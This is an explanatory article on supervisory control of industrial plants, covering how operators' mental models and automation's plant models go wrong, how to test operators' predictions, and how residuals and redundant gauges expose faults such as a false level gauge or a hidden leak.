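# Imperfect models of a plant, and how operators and automation should share responsibility for controlling it

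## Supervisory control and the two models of a plant

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes, while the automation runs the moment-to-moment control loops. Operators of refineries, power stations and airliners work this way. The plant is the physical process they control, such as a distillation column, a reactor or an aircraft. Its dynamics are how its state changes over time in response to control actions and disturbances, including any delays.

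The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with managing people, in which a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) set out this comparison after a workshop of nine specialists. In its strict definition, the computer must close a control loop of its own, measuring the plant through sensors and acting on it through valves or motors with only blanket permission from the person. Its most ordinary example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse doors that close automatically. Engineers also use the term for the layer of software that sends targets to lower-level controllers. IEEE's *Supervisory Control* covers both uses, so a plant's documents may describe a "supervisory" system without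 mentioning an operator.

Supervisory control came out of space flight. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence, trace it to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment. Sheridan proposed putting part of the control intelligence on board and leaving the rest with the ground controllers. The same split also solves the problem in a refinery, where signals arrive immediately but one person cannot work hundreds of valves by hand.

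### What the supervisor does

Suppose a vessel holds liquid between two stages of a chemical plant, and an automatic controller adjusts a valve to keep the level at a target, the setpoint. Sheridan lists five functions that remain with the operator. The operator plans by deciding what level the vessel should hold and when to start or stop the process. The operator then teaches the computer by entering the setpoint, changing the controller's mode or altering its program. While the controller runs, the operator monitors the plant, dividing attention among the displays to check that it stays close to its setpoint. If it drifts or something abnormal happens, the operator intervenes by giving the computer new instructions or working the valve directly. Afterwards, the operator learns from what happened and can better predict new situations.

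Hawley and colleagues explain that these functions form loops of different lengths. Monitoring leads to more monitoring within seconds or minutes, because an odd reading prompts the operator to look further. Intervention leads back to teaching, because the computer usually needs a new goal after the operator steps in. Learning informs the next round of planning, in a loop that may take months.

An earlier version of the list, in Sheridan's (1984) *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, had six functions. It put "discover" between monitoring and intervening, since the supervisor has to find out that the automation has failed or has finished its task. The shorter list treats this as part of monitoring, which is simpler but obscures the fact that an operator can watch every display attentively and still discover neither if the displays are wrong.

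The operator's share of control varies from plant to plant. In the nuclear stations that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic systems activate the control rods and emergency coolant in response to extreme abnormalities. Operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. In 1984 most specialists thought people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine conditions, partly because engineers could not write down the equations and criteria a computer would need.

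### Where the models sit

A person or machine needs some description of how a plant behaves to control it with foresight. Sheridan's 1984 report for the US Office of Naval Research shows where these descriptions are held by building up a diagram one element at a time. The first version has only a person and a process, joined by displays and controls. Its only model is the mental model, which is what the operator believes about the plant's structure, present state and likely response.

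Sheridan then adds a decision aid, a computer (or a colleague) that answers the operator's questions and gives advice. The aid needs a computer model of the process. Next, he puts a control computer between the operator and the plant, then splits it into an upper computer that communicates with the operator and one or more lower computers that run the individual tasks. In the fullest single-operator version, one part of the upper computer coordinates the lower ones and another gives advice, each using its own internal model. "The automation's model" can therefore mean several models in one control room, which are not guaranteed to agree.

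The diagram also separates the plant's true state from what anyone measures. Sheridan writes X for the true state variables, Y for the measurements that reach the operator and Y′ for those that reach the decision aid. Either set may include measurements that the other lacks. X is knowable only by experiment. The operator, like every other party controlling a plant, works from measurements plus a model.

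The operator needs a model even if the computer has one. Without an understanding of the process, Sheridan argues, a person can control it only by trial and error on the real plant. With a model, the operator can first run the trial mentally and work out which way a variable will move, how strongly, and whether it will settle or keep climbing. The operator also needs some understanding of outside influences on the plant, such as disturbances and time limits.

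The computer needs a model because many quantities are inconvenient to measure. An estimator is a program that runs a model of the plant alongside the plant, keeps the model's values close to the available measurements, and calculates the quantities that aren't measured. The controller then acts on these estimates. A simpler controller may contain no equations of the plant, but tuning it still requires assuming that opening a certain valve raises the level, and roughly how fast. These assumptions form an implicit model, and an engineer can easily forget that it is there.

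Model error is any difference between what a model predicts and what the plant does. Sheridan and Hennessy expected it in every model of the plant. The operator's mental model may differ from the plant, the computer's model may differ from both, and even the designer's model may miss ways in which the parts interact. They called making these models agree a central issue for research and design. But the models also need to match the plant, since two models can agree perfectly and both be false. Sheridan's report uses separate measures for how definite a model's expectations are and how well they correspond to the truth or to another model.

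An experiment in the same report shows one way that gaps in a person's understanding get built into a machine. Frank Laritz, a master's student at MIT, gave five people a closed box containing a small network of resistors. They varied two inputs, watched two outputs and switched single faults on and off until they could write rules for telling which fault was present. Laritz turned each person's rules into a diagnostic program. The best program passed all 13 tests, including tests of double and partial faults that had not been used to write the rules. Another participant's program passed between 6 and 11, depending on how Laritz combined the rules.

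Laritz then wrote rules for a larger network with eight possible faults. This program recognised the healthy state and every complete fault that occurred alone. When two resistors failed together, it named a genuine fault in only 18 of 28 cases, and it identified 4 of 8 partial faults. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one author and one network, and the first round shows that rules can sometimes handle faults beyond their author's experience. Still, Sheridan concludes that nobody should expect such a program for a complex system to do well on kinds of failure that its expert never met. A program built from the experience of an operator's colleagues may therefore have the same gaps as that experience.

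### Authority, responsibility and the division of control

Authority is the power to choose and carry out an action on the plant, or to block another's action. An operator who may open a valve has authority over it. An interlock, a device that physically prevents the valve from opening under certain conditions, also has authority over it, and under those conditions its authority exceeds the operator's.

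Responsibility can mean a share in causing an outcome or a duty to answer for it, and people constantly confuse the two after accidents. A plant manager may have to answer for a spill without having touched a control that day. A corroded sensor can be a major cause of the same spill, but it has no duty to answer for it. The fact that an operator pressed the last button shows at most that the operator helped cause the accident.

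A person and an automated system can divide the work by trading control or by sharing it. When they trade control, they pass a function from one to the other, and only one performs it at a time. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an airliner's lateral and vertical navigation. Pilots usually handle both during take-off. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation, and in the cruise they often hand over both. During the descent they may take one back. It would therefore be impractical to assign each function permanently to the pilots or to the automation.

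An operator and a computer share control when they work on the same function at the same time. Inagaki distinguishes three forms of sharing. The computer can extend the operator's abilities, as power steering adds to a driver's strength. It can relieve the operator of some effort, as a lane-keeping system does by adding a little torque to the wheel. Or the two can divide the job, as when the driver steers and the computer holds the speed.

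Early trials by Leon Charny, a doctoral student working with Sheridan, show how useful partition can be. People had to find the most rewarding path across a grid in which brighter points carried higher rewards. They did this poorly by eye, which surprised the researchers. They did much better when they marked a few points for the path to pass through and the computer calculated the best route between them. The trials were informal and used a toy problem, and the computer knew all the rewards exactly, which is never true of a plant.

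Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, write that the main design question in sharing control is which tasks to give the operator and which to give the automation. In trading control, the main question is when to hand control over and when to take it back. Both questions are harder to answer when the models of the plant are in doubt.

### Skills, rules, reasoning and error

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, sorted human performance into three levels that have become standard in this field. Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention, as when an experienced operator eases a hand valve to a new position. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar condition and applies a stored procedure, such as opening the drain when the high-level alarm sounds. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule fits, so operators must use their mental model to work out what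 the plant is doing, predict the results of possible actions and weigh them against the goals. The boundaries between levels shift with practice, and an expert may do by skill what a novice does by rule. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues still treated knowledge-based work as the operator's alone, with most skill-based and many rule-based tasks passing to the machine. AI systems that reason through unfamiliar problems have since weakened that division.

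Errors differ in where they arise. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. For example, an operator means to close the inlet valve but closes the outlet valve beside it. In a mistake, the operator does what they intended, but the intention is wrong. A mistake is knowledge-based when the wrong intention comes from reasoning with an incomplete or false mental model in a situation that no familiar rule fits.

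The psychologist James Reason, whom the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips. Mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and people may dispute them even after they are pointed out. A person can notice a slip because the action doesn't match the intention, but after a mistake everything appears to have gone according to plan. Sheridan and Hennessy add a third class of failure, in which the task demands more time, knowledge or precision than the person has. They thought better design was generally more effective against all three than better training or greater effort.

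### A vessel with a false gauge

A constructed example brings these elements together. A vessel 10 m high, with a base of 5 square metres, holds 4 m of liquid. Each hour 30 cubic metres enter and 20 leave. The surplus raises the level by

(30 − 20) ÷ 5 = 2 m an hour.

The vessel has 6 m of empty height left and will overflow in three hours if both flows stay as they are. But the level gauge is faulty and shows the level falling slowly. The operator and the automatic level controller both use that gauge.

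Both models may be right about the plant's dynamics. The operator knows that more inflow or less outflow raises the level, and the controller's tuning assumes it. But both models are wrong about the plant's present state, so sound reasoning from them leads to the harmful action. If the controller responds to the apparent fall by shutting the outlet completely, the level will rise by 6 m an hour and the three hours will shrink to one. The operator would see this as a sensible response. Switching to manual would change little, because an operator who trusts the gauge would close the same valve.

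An operator who has meters for the two flows and thinks to compare them can see that more liquid enters than leaves, so the level should not be falling. The familiar rules don't cover this conflict. The gauge or a flow meter may have failed, or the vessel may be leaking more than 10 cubic metres an hour, in which case the level really is falling and the gauge is right. Cutting the inflow is the correct response to a false gauge, but with a leak it would empty the vessel sooner. It is unclear whether the operator or the controller should act, because the operator has to choose between these explanations with a mental model that has just proved unreliable, while the controller keeps acting on a signal that may be false.

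## Testing what the operator believes about the plant

The operator with the false gauge understood how the vessel behaves but was wrong about how much liquid it held. Another operator might know the level but be wrong about how it will respond. A test of a mental model has to catch both errors. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models by their use in describing a system, explaining what it is doing and predicting what it will do next. Predictions are the easiest of these to check, because they can be compared with what the plant or a simulator then does.

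### What people get wrong about plant dynamics

Delays cause much of the difficulty. Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*. Dead time is the wait before the plant starts to respond, as when hot liquid must travel down a long pipe to reach a thermometer. A time constant is the time an action needs to take effect, as when a large tank warms slowly. An information delay is the wait between the effect and the operator learning of it, as when a laboratory takes an hour to analyse a sample. All three can look the same to an operator, who knows only that time passes between acting and learning the result.

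Berndt Brehmer of the Swedish National Defence College studied delays with a computer game in which the player sends fire-fighting units across a map of forest. The fire spreads while the units travel, so the player has to send enough of them for the fire they will meet on arrival. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder first had ten students fight 28 fires each. Some fires started close to the units and needed one unit, and others started far away and needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. But they had moved nearly all their units to new positions before each fire began, so it was hard to tell whether they knew how long anything took.

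For a second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder recruited 40 students and banned any movement before a fire started. The students initially sent as many units to close fires as to distant ones. With practice they learned to respond quickly and heavily to every fire, and the most successful students did this more. The average response rose from 1.6 units to 2.5. Because 2.5 is the mean of one and four, anyone looking only at the average would have thought the students had learned the delays perfectly. The 40 students lost their base in 84 of 800 games, compared with 2 of 280 in the first experiment. The second game also ran twice as fast, although the researchers doubted that this explained the difference.

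Brehmer and Elg simplified the task further. Their 46 students only had to decide whether a fire needed one unit or two, and saw the right answer after every mistake. After 60 practice fires they still hadn't learned the time constants, and tended to send more units than necessary.

Sending too many fire engines is usually just expensive, but a plant operator who keeps adding heat because the temperature hasn't moved yet will overshoot when the response arrives. The game's delays were also relatively easy to handle, because players could watch the units travelling. In Brehmer's earlier experiments, people had much more trouble with dead time and late reports, which they had to infer. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people may understand the general nature of a dynamic problem but be unable to handle its quantities. A test should therefore score the direction of a predicted change separately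 from its size and timing.

Accumulation causes a different error. In the earlier example, 30 cubic metres enter the vessel each hour and 20 leave. If the operator cuts the inflow to 25, the level keeps rising, but at 1 m an hour instead of 2. Someone who expects the level to follow the inflow will predict a fall. In the experiment in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), each action changed both a stock and the disturbance acting on it. People controlled the stock worse as the effect on the disturbance grew stronger, whether it worked for or against them. Diehl could not show that a longer delay made any difference, so the length of a delay is not always a good guide to how hard a process is to control.

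Diehl's task also shows on a small scale how control loops interact, since each correction creates part of the next problem. A real plant has many such connections. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list them, and slow response, among the features that give highly automated plants their distinct skill requirements. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974) adds that several control strategies may be available for the same process. Two operators may therefore make different moves without either having a false model, and an examiner who marks only the moves will misjudge one of them.

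In some plants, a measurement first moves in the opposite direction to its eventual change. When a boiler suddenly has to supply more steam, the pressure in its drum falls, the steam bubbles in the water expand and the water level rises, even though the drum is losing water. An operator who reacts by cutting the feedwater makes the coming shortage worse. Brehmer's game has no response of this kind, so we can't tell from its results how well people handle one. A test for boiler operators therefore needs a separate question about this initial rise in water level.

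### Whether theory helps

Morris (1983), in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, tested whether teaching operators the underlying theory helps. The study used PLANT, a simulated production process in which fluid flows through tanks joined by valves. All four groups received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, a second also learned the principles behind the plant's dynamics, a third also learned procedures for operating it, and the fourth learned both and how they were related. All participants then had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures.

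A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. But they did equally well at production, and *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) reports that they were equally good at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. The groups taught procedures kept the process steadier, but teaching the principles had no apparent effect.

Rouse and Morris list four earlier process-control studies with similar results, beginning with Crossman and Cooke's 1962 work on slow processes. In these studies, training in theory failed to improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Scores on tests of fundamental understanding didn't correlate significantly with control performance either. In a 1959 study of electronics troubleshooting, trainees knew the most theory and were worst at finding faults immediately after their course. Three years later they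 knew less theory but found faults better.

These results don't show that understanding is useless. Rouse and Morris think the trainees lacked guidance in using their knowledge, or had received it in an unsuitable form. A person can correctly state that a level depends on the balance of two flows and still fail to predict what a particular vessel will do in the next half hour. A written theory exam is therefore a poor substitute for asking operators about the plant itself. Morris recommended evaluating operators on the real or simulated process as well as with verbal questions.

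### Controlling a system and watching it

Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, asked whether people who have controlled a system detect its failures better than people who have only watched it. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor's dynamics changed abruptly, making it harder to steady, and participants pulled a trigger when they noticed. If they missed the change, the system began returning to normal after six seconds.

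The 18 students worked in three groups over six days. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, a second did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout. People at the joystick detected the changes faster and more accurately than people watching the autopilot. People who had already controlled for three days also monitored better than people monitoring for the first time. Familiarity with the equipment probably does not explain this, because the group that monitored throughout did not improve in its second three days. Monitoring first gave people at most a small advantage when they took control, and it had disappeared by the second day of testing.

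The size of the effect depends heavily on the study's design. In *The effects of participatory mode and task workload*, an earlier study by the same pair, each person did both tasks, and the advantage of controlling was only about a fifth as large. The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. Kessel and Wickens attributed it to what people felt through the joystick, but *Is Something Wrong?*, a review by Gawron (2019), reports that detection did not suffer when they later removed the stick's resistance. Kessel and Wickens also suggested that a person in control can test a suspicion by making a small movement and watching the response. This is more relevant to a control room, where an operator might do the same with a valve.

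Gawron also describes contrary evidence from Ephrath and Curry, who had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with automation handling none, some or all of the control. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were controlling by hand. William Rouse proposed that controlling helps if it provides useful clues about the failure and leaves enough attention to notice them, but otherwise only adds work. This explanation fits both results. In a later study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task manually and under 40% when they monitored automation doing it.

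These results support giving people who monitor a system some practice at controlling it manually. They don't show how much practice a process operator needs, because the participants controlled cursors and aircraft that responded in seconds, while a distillation column may take hours to respond.

### How monitoring erodes knowledge

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators who only monitor lose knowledge they need when the automation fails, including long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and they retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching can't replace this practice, because trainees understand and remember little of what they are taught without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the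 skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

The second kind of knowledge is the operator's running picture of the plant's state. It is made up more of the operator's predictions, decisions and upcoming tasks than of readings. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture. An operator who has been monitoring and must act quickly has only minimal information to act on. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

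Automation can also hide the evidence an operator needs to update their picture of the plant. Suppose our vessel develops a small leak. The level controller closes the outlet a little to compensate, and the level stays at its setpoint. An operator watching the level sees nothing wrong until the outlet is fully shut and the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge called this camouflage. A test should therefore include questions about what the automation is doing as well as what the plant is doing.

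Bainbridge supported the argument with other people's research and reports from industry, not with an experiment of her own. A direct test would measure the same control-room operators' predictions before and after a long period of monitoring, and compare them with those of operators who had kept practising manual control. Kerstholt and Passenier came close to this in an experiment with 30 maritime students, which Gawron summarises. Some students had to enter values into a diagnostic aid, while others received its diagnosis automatically. Both versions gave the same advice, but the students with the automatic version took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed the aid, the students who had entered values approached problems in a more structured way. This supports the idea that people lose something when they leave the thinking to automation, but the evidence comes from one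 short experiment with students.

Recent work with control-room operators addresses the question less directly. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear power stations and ran simulator trials at different levels of automation. They were studying situation awareness, meaning how well operators perceive and understand the plant's state and predict where it is heading. They identified training quality and changes in stress as the main drivers of its decline. Both findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument, but neither isolates the effect of lost practice. Event reports also leave out operators who monitored for years without an incident.

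Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict operators' scores on SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. Its average error was 13.8%. The network is useful for estimating how aware operators feel, but an operator with a false picture of the plant may still feel well informed.

### Scoring a belief

An examiner can score an operator's beliefs with Sheridan's separate measures of definiteness and truth. He calls the first one knowledge, and it shows how far a belief narrows down the possibilities. Its unit is the bit, which is the amount a person gains by ruling out half of a set of equally likely options. Suppose a plant could be in any of 16 states. Someone with no idea which one gives them all the same probability, and the uncertainty, or entropy, of that belief is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Now suppose an operator gives one state a probability of 1/2, two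 others 1/4 each and the remaining 13 no chance. To find the entropy of this belief, multiply each probability by the logarithm of its inverse and add the results:

½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¼ × log₂ 4 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

The operator's knowledge is therefore 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 bits. It would still be 2.5 bits if the plant were in one of the 13 states the operator had ruled out. Sheridan uses "know" to mean having specific ideas or acting with certainty, and people can do both while being wrong.

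The second measure, calibration, compares the belief with a reference, such as the truth. One of his formulas for it is relative entropy, which is the sum of q × log₂(q ÷ p) over all possible outcomes, where q is the reference probability of an outcome and p is the operator's probability. A score of zero means perfect agreement, and higher scores mean worse calibration.

Suppose that a certain change makes a temperature rise in 90% of simulator runs and fall in the other 10%. The operator expects a rise with probability 0.2 and a fall with probability 0.8. The miscalibration is

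0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 1.95 − 0.30 = 1.65 bits.

An operator who admitted to having no idea, and gave each outcome a probability of 0.5, would have no knowledge by the first measure, while the one who expects a fall has 0.28 bits. On the second measure, the undecided operator would score 0.53 bits, because their beliefs are much closer to the truth than those of the operator who expects a fall.

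If the operator gives a rise no chance, the formula divides 0.9 by zero and the miscalibration becomes infinite. Sheridan thinks this makes sense because Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that a gauge is false, then sees a reading that is 100 times as likely with a false gauge as with a sound one. The operator should now put the chance at about 50%, and a second, independent reading of the same strength should raise it to 99%. An operator who started at zero will stay there after any number of readings, and could come to suspect the gauge only by abandoning the original assumption rather than updating it.

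### A prediction test

The examiner runs a simulator to a steady condition, pauses it and leaves the normal displays visible. The examiner then announces a change, such as a cut in the vessel's inflow from 30 to 25 cubic metres an hour, and asks how the level will change over the next half hour. The operator divides 100 points among rising, falling and staying the same, and estimates how far the level will move and when the movement will become visible. In this example, the correct answer is a rise of 0.5 m. The questions should cover delays, accumulation, interacting loops and any variable that first moves the wrong way.

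Some questions should distinguish operators who hold a common false belief from those who hold the true one. Rouse and Morris describe students who kept naive ideas about motion even after university physics courses, perhaps because everyday experience seldom contradicts those ideas. An operator's false belief can survive years of normal running for the same reason, and questions only about normal running will not expose it.

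Before restarting the simulator, the examiner asks why the operator made the prediction and what reading would change the operator's mind. The second question matters because, as Sheridan reports, Rouse found that people searching for faults tend to look for evidence that confirms their suspicion and neglect evidence against it. If two different reasons could have led to the same answer, the examiner can ask another question to which they would lead to different answers. The examiner should also ask whether the operator considers any outcome given zero points impossible or only unlikely.

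The examiner then lets the simulator continue and scores the prediction. When there is only one run, the reference probability of the actual outcome is 1, so the miscalibration reduces to log₂(1 ÷ p), where p is the probability the operator gave that outcome. An operator who gave it 20 points out of 100 scores 2.3 bits. The examiner should average the scores for each type of question separately, since a single overall average can hide the sort of error that Brehmer's students made.

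It also helps to ask operators whether they expect each answer to be right. Sheridan proposed comparing how often people predict success when they succeed with how often they predict it when they fail. If an operator gets 20 answers right and 20 wrong, and expected success on 16 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, the rates are 80% and 60%. This operator's confidence is therefore only a weak guide to when to trust their judgement.

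The examiner then repeats the test with unfamiliar faults, including false instruments. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but Bainbridge points out that simulators can present rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. The operator need not name every fault correctly. An operator's knowledge will always be incomplete, and Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, propose two minimum standards for it. It should be sound, meaning that what the operator knows and infers is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is behaving badly. An operator who says "this level can't be right, and I don't know why" has met the second standard for that fault.

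Plant managers can check Bainbridge's argument on their own staff by repeating the test with new questions after several months of monitoring. Testing some operators shortly after they come on shift and others later would show how much their answers depend on their running picture of the plant's state.

### What each method misses

An operator may make a wrong prediction because they misread the displays, rather than because their model is false. Rouse and Morris describe three studies in which people seemed to give the wrong weight to a system's past values when predicting its future ones. The researchers had assumed that participants read those values accurately. If participants were instead looking for visual patterns in the plotted line, their models may have been the best possible for what they saw. Asking operators to state the plant's present condition before they make a prediction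 helps separate the two causes.

An operator's performance at the controls depends on perception, reasoning and manual skill. Operators can also perform well without an accurate model, as when a student puts out a fire by sending every available unit. Some researchers infer a person's mental model by adjusting a mathematical one until it performs as well as the person. But there are infinitely many imperfect models, and matching someone's overall score doesn't prove that a model reproduces that person's misconceptions.

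Asking operators to think aloud reveals what they are thinking about, but much less about how they reach their conclusions. Operators who picture the plant may distort that picture when they put it into words, and air traffic controllers have had trouble describing their mental pictures. This problem may affect experts most if, as Rouse and Morris suggest, their models rely on abstract patterns. In interviews, people may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. In process-control experiments that Rouse and Morris cite, what operators said they would do differed from what they did.

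The prediction test also depends on the accuracy of its simulator. Bainbridge noted that engineers may be able to foresee a fault without knowing how the plant would behave during it. The "correct" answer is then only another model's prediction, and an operator who is right about the plant could lose marks for disagreeing with it. Examiners can take some questions from recordings of real events at the plant, but these cover only faults that have already happened.

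## Testing the automation's model and the errors both share

An engineer can test the automation's model in the same way as an operator's, by comparing its predictions with what the plant does. The test should use predictions made well ahead. If the vessel's level is rising by 2 m an hour, it rises only about 3 cm in a minute, so a model that always predicts "no change" will look nearly perfect over one minute but be wrong by 1 m over half an hour. The test should also cover start-up, low throughput and faulty instruments, because the model is most likely to be wrong in conditions its designers weren't thinking about.

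### What the automation's model leaves out

A controller with fixed tuning contains a few numbers that set how strongly it reacts, but no equations of the plant. An engineer chooses these numbers for one operating range. One example is a controller for a heater that uses steam to warm water flowing through a pipe. At half the flow, the same extra steam raises the temperature twice as much, and the warmed water takes twice as long to reach a thermometer downstream. A controller tuned at full flow will then keep adding heat before the warmed water reaches the thermometer, and the temperature may swing between too hot and too cold. Engineers can check for this problem by making the same small setpoint change at several flow rates.

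Start-up can take a plant even further from its normal range. In 2014 a reactor exploded during the restart of Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Nancy Leveson of MIT reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that Shell had configured the control system for normal operation. The system gave the operators little or no help during start-up, and it didn't stop the process when temperature and pressure reached unsafe levels.

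A power grid's state estimator combines measurements from some of the lines and substations with equations that model the network, and calculates the voltages and flows everywhere else. The model includes a list of the lines in service, so its calculations omit any change that hasn't reached that list. If a line has tripped but is still listed, the calculated flows can't match the measured ones, and the estimator finds either no solution or one with a large error. Engineers can test an estimator by withholding a good measurement to see whether it calculates the right value, and by giving it a false line status to see whether anyone notices.

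In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to forecast how the plant would respond to different sequences of moves. It picks the sequence that best meets the targets without breaking any limits, makes only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Engineers often build the model by moving each valve slightly during normal running and fitting equations to the response. Such a model leaves out disturbances that no sensor measures and changes in how the plant responds under other conditions. Outside the conditions it was fitted to, even the direction of a forecast can be wrong. In some reactors, for example, extra heat increases the yield up to a certain temperature and reduces it beyond that. If the model was fitted below that temperature and the reactor is running above it, the controller will respond to a falling yield by adding heat, which reduces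 the yield further.

These controllers usually correct their forecasts by attributing any gap between forecast and measurement to an unmeasured disturbance. In our vessel, 30 cubic metres enter and 20 leave each hour, but the faulty gauge shows the level falling by 0.1 m an hour. The controller would infer a leak of 10.5 cubic metres an hour and close the outlet to compensate, although there is no leak. Engineers should record the inferred disturbance, because a large value that persists is a sign of a fault in the model, the instruments or the plant.

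A learned model, such as a neural network, is built from records of past plant operation, so it leaves out whatever those records lack, which usually includes the most serious accidents. In unfamiliar conditions it still produces a number, often without any sign that the number is unreliable.

Records of normal running can cause errors in a learned model too. A good level controller adjusts the outlet whenever the inflow changes, so the recorded level stays almost still whatever the inflow. A network trained to predict level from inflow alone may therefore learn that inflow has no effect, and its predictions will be badly wrong if the outlet valve sticks. To avoid this, engineers need some records in which people moved the valves deliberately. They should also test the model on whole periods and operating conditions kept out of its training. Testing it on randomly chosen minutes is much too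 easy, because each minute closely resembles the neighbouring minutes in the training data.

### How feedback control hides a slow fault

A level controller can "camouflage" (Bainbridge's term) a slowly growing leak for many hours. Suppose the vessel has a cross-section of 5 square metres and is steady at 4 m, with 30 cubic metres entering and leaving each hour. A leak begins, and its rate rises by 2 cubic metres an hour every hour. The controller gradually closes the outlet to compensate, so the level stays at 4 m for 15 hours. By then the outlet is shut and the leak equals the inflow. An hour later the leak has grown to 32 cubic metres an hour, and the level is falling by (32 − 30) ÷ 5 = 0.4 m an hour. After 19 hours it is falling by 1.6 m an hour, and about half an hour later the vessel is empty.

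The outlet flow, however, has been declining since the first hour. Plant staff therefore need to watch a controller's output and how far that output is from its limit, as well as the quantity it controls.

Something similar happened in northern Ohio before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*. Generators there were automatically adjusting their reactive power to support the voltage. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work, but supplying more of it raises the voltage. When an operator at FirstEnergy, the local utility, phoned power stations to ask for more, several replied that they were already at or near their limits. The problem was not completely hidden, because the operator could see voltages sagging. But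 FirstEnergy had not been monitoring its reactive reserves as industry rules required, and the voltages alone were a poor guide to how little reserve was left.

### What a residual shows

A residual is a measured value minus the value that a model predicted for it. In the vessel with the false gauge, the mass balance predicts that the level will rise by 2 m an hour, while the gauge shows it falling by 0.1. The residual is

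−0.1 − 2 = −2.1 m an hour.

To decide whether the residual matters, an engineer has to know how large it could be from instrument error alone. If each flow meter may be out by 1 cubic metre an hour, the predicted rise may be out by (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4 m an hour at worst. The residual here is 2.1 m an hour, about five times that. If individual gauge readings also scatter by about 2 cm, an alarm could be set to sound when the predicted and measured levels differ by 10 cm. It would sound after about three minutes, and the vessel would not overflow for three hours.

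A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms, which operators learn to ignore. Some faults are too small for the test to detect at any threshold. A leak of 1 cubic metre an hour changes the level by 0.2 m an hour, which is within the flow meters' possible error. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a constant meter error accumulates in the same way as a leak.

An estimator can make a residual look smaller than it should. Suppose it predicts the level every minute, then moves its estimate halfway towards the gauge reading. If the mass balance and the gauge move apart by 3.5 cm a minute, the residual settles at 7 cm, because the estimator keeps removing half the gap. Without the correction, the residual would reach 2.1 m in an hour. The estimate also follows the false gauge reading downwards. Engineers who want to test the gauge should therefore also run a mass balance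 that they don't correct with its readings.

Even a very large residual doesn't show whether the sensor, the model or the plant is at fault. This one could come from a faulty gauge, from an inflow meter that reads 30 cubic metres an hour when only 19.5 are entering, or from a leak of 10.5 cubic metres an hour. It could also come from a drain that is missing from the model and that someone opened for a good reason. The plant would then be working properly and the model would be wrong, but the numbers would be the same as for a leak.

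The residual does rule out some explanations. An error in the vessel's base area, for example, could change how fast the model predicts the level will rise, but could never turn the rise into a fall. A second level gauge narrows the possibilities further:

| What is wrong | Gauge A minus mass balance | Gauge B minus mass balance | Gauge A minus gauge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge A | Large | Near zero | Large |
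| Gauge B | Near zero | Large | Large |
| A flow meter, a leak or a drain missing from the model | Large | Large | Near zero |
| Both gauges, in the same way | Large | Large | Near zero |

The last two rows are identical, so the operator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as another flow meter upstream or a colleague who can look for liquid on the floor. The last row is also a reason to choose a second gauge that works on a different principle and has its own connection to the vessel. If both gauges measure pressure through the same small pipe, a blockage in that pipe can make both show the same false level.

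### When the operator and the automation are both wrong

Suppose the operator and the automation are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose that a faulty sensor misleads both of them 2% of the time, and each is still wrong 5% of the time overall. During the other 98% of the time, each must be wrong for its own reasons at a rate of 0.03 ÷ 0.98 = 3.06%. The chance that both are wrong is

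0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209,

or about 2.1%. This is more than eight times the figure for independent errors, although neither party has become any less reliable.

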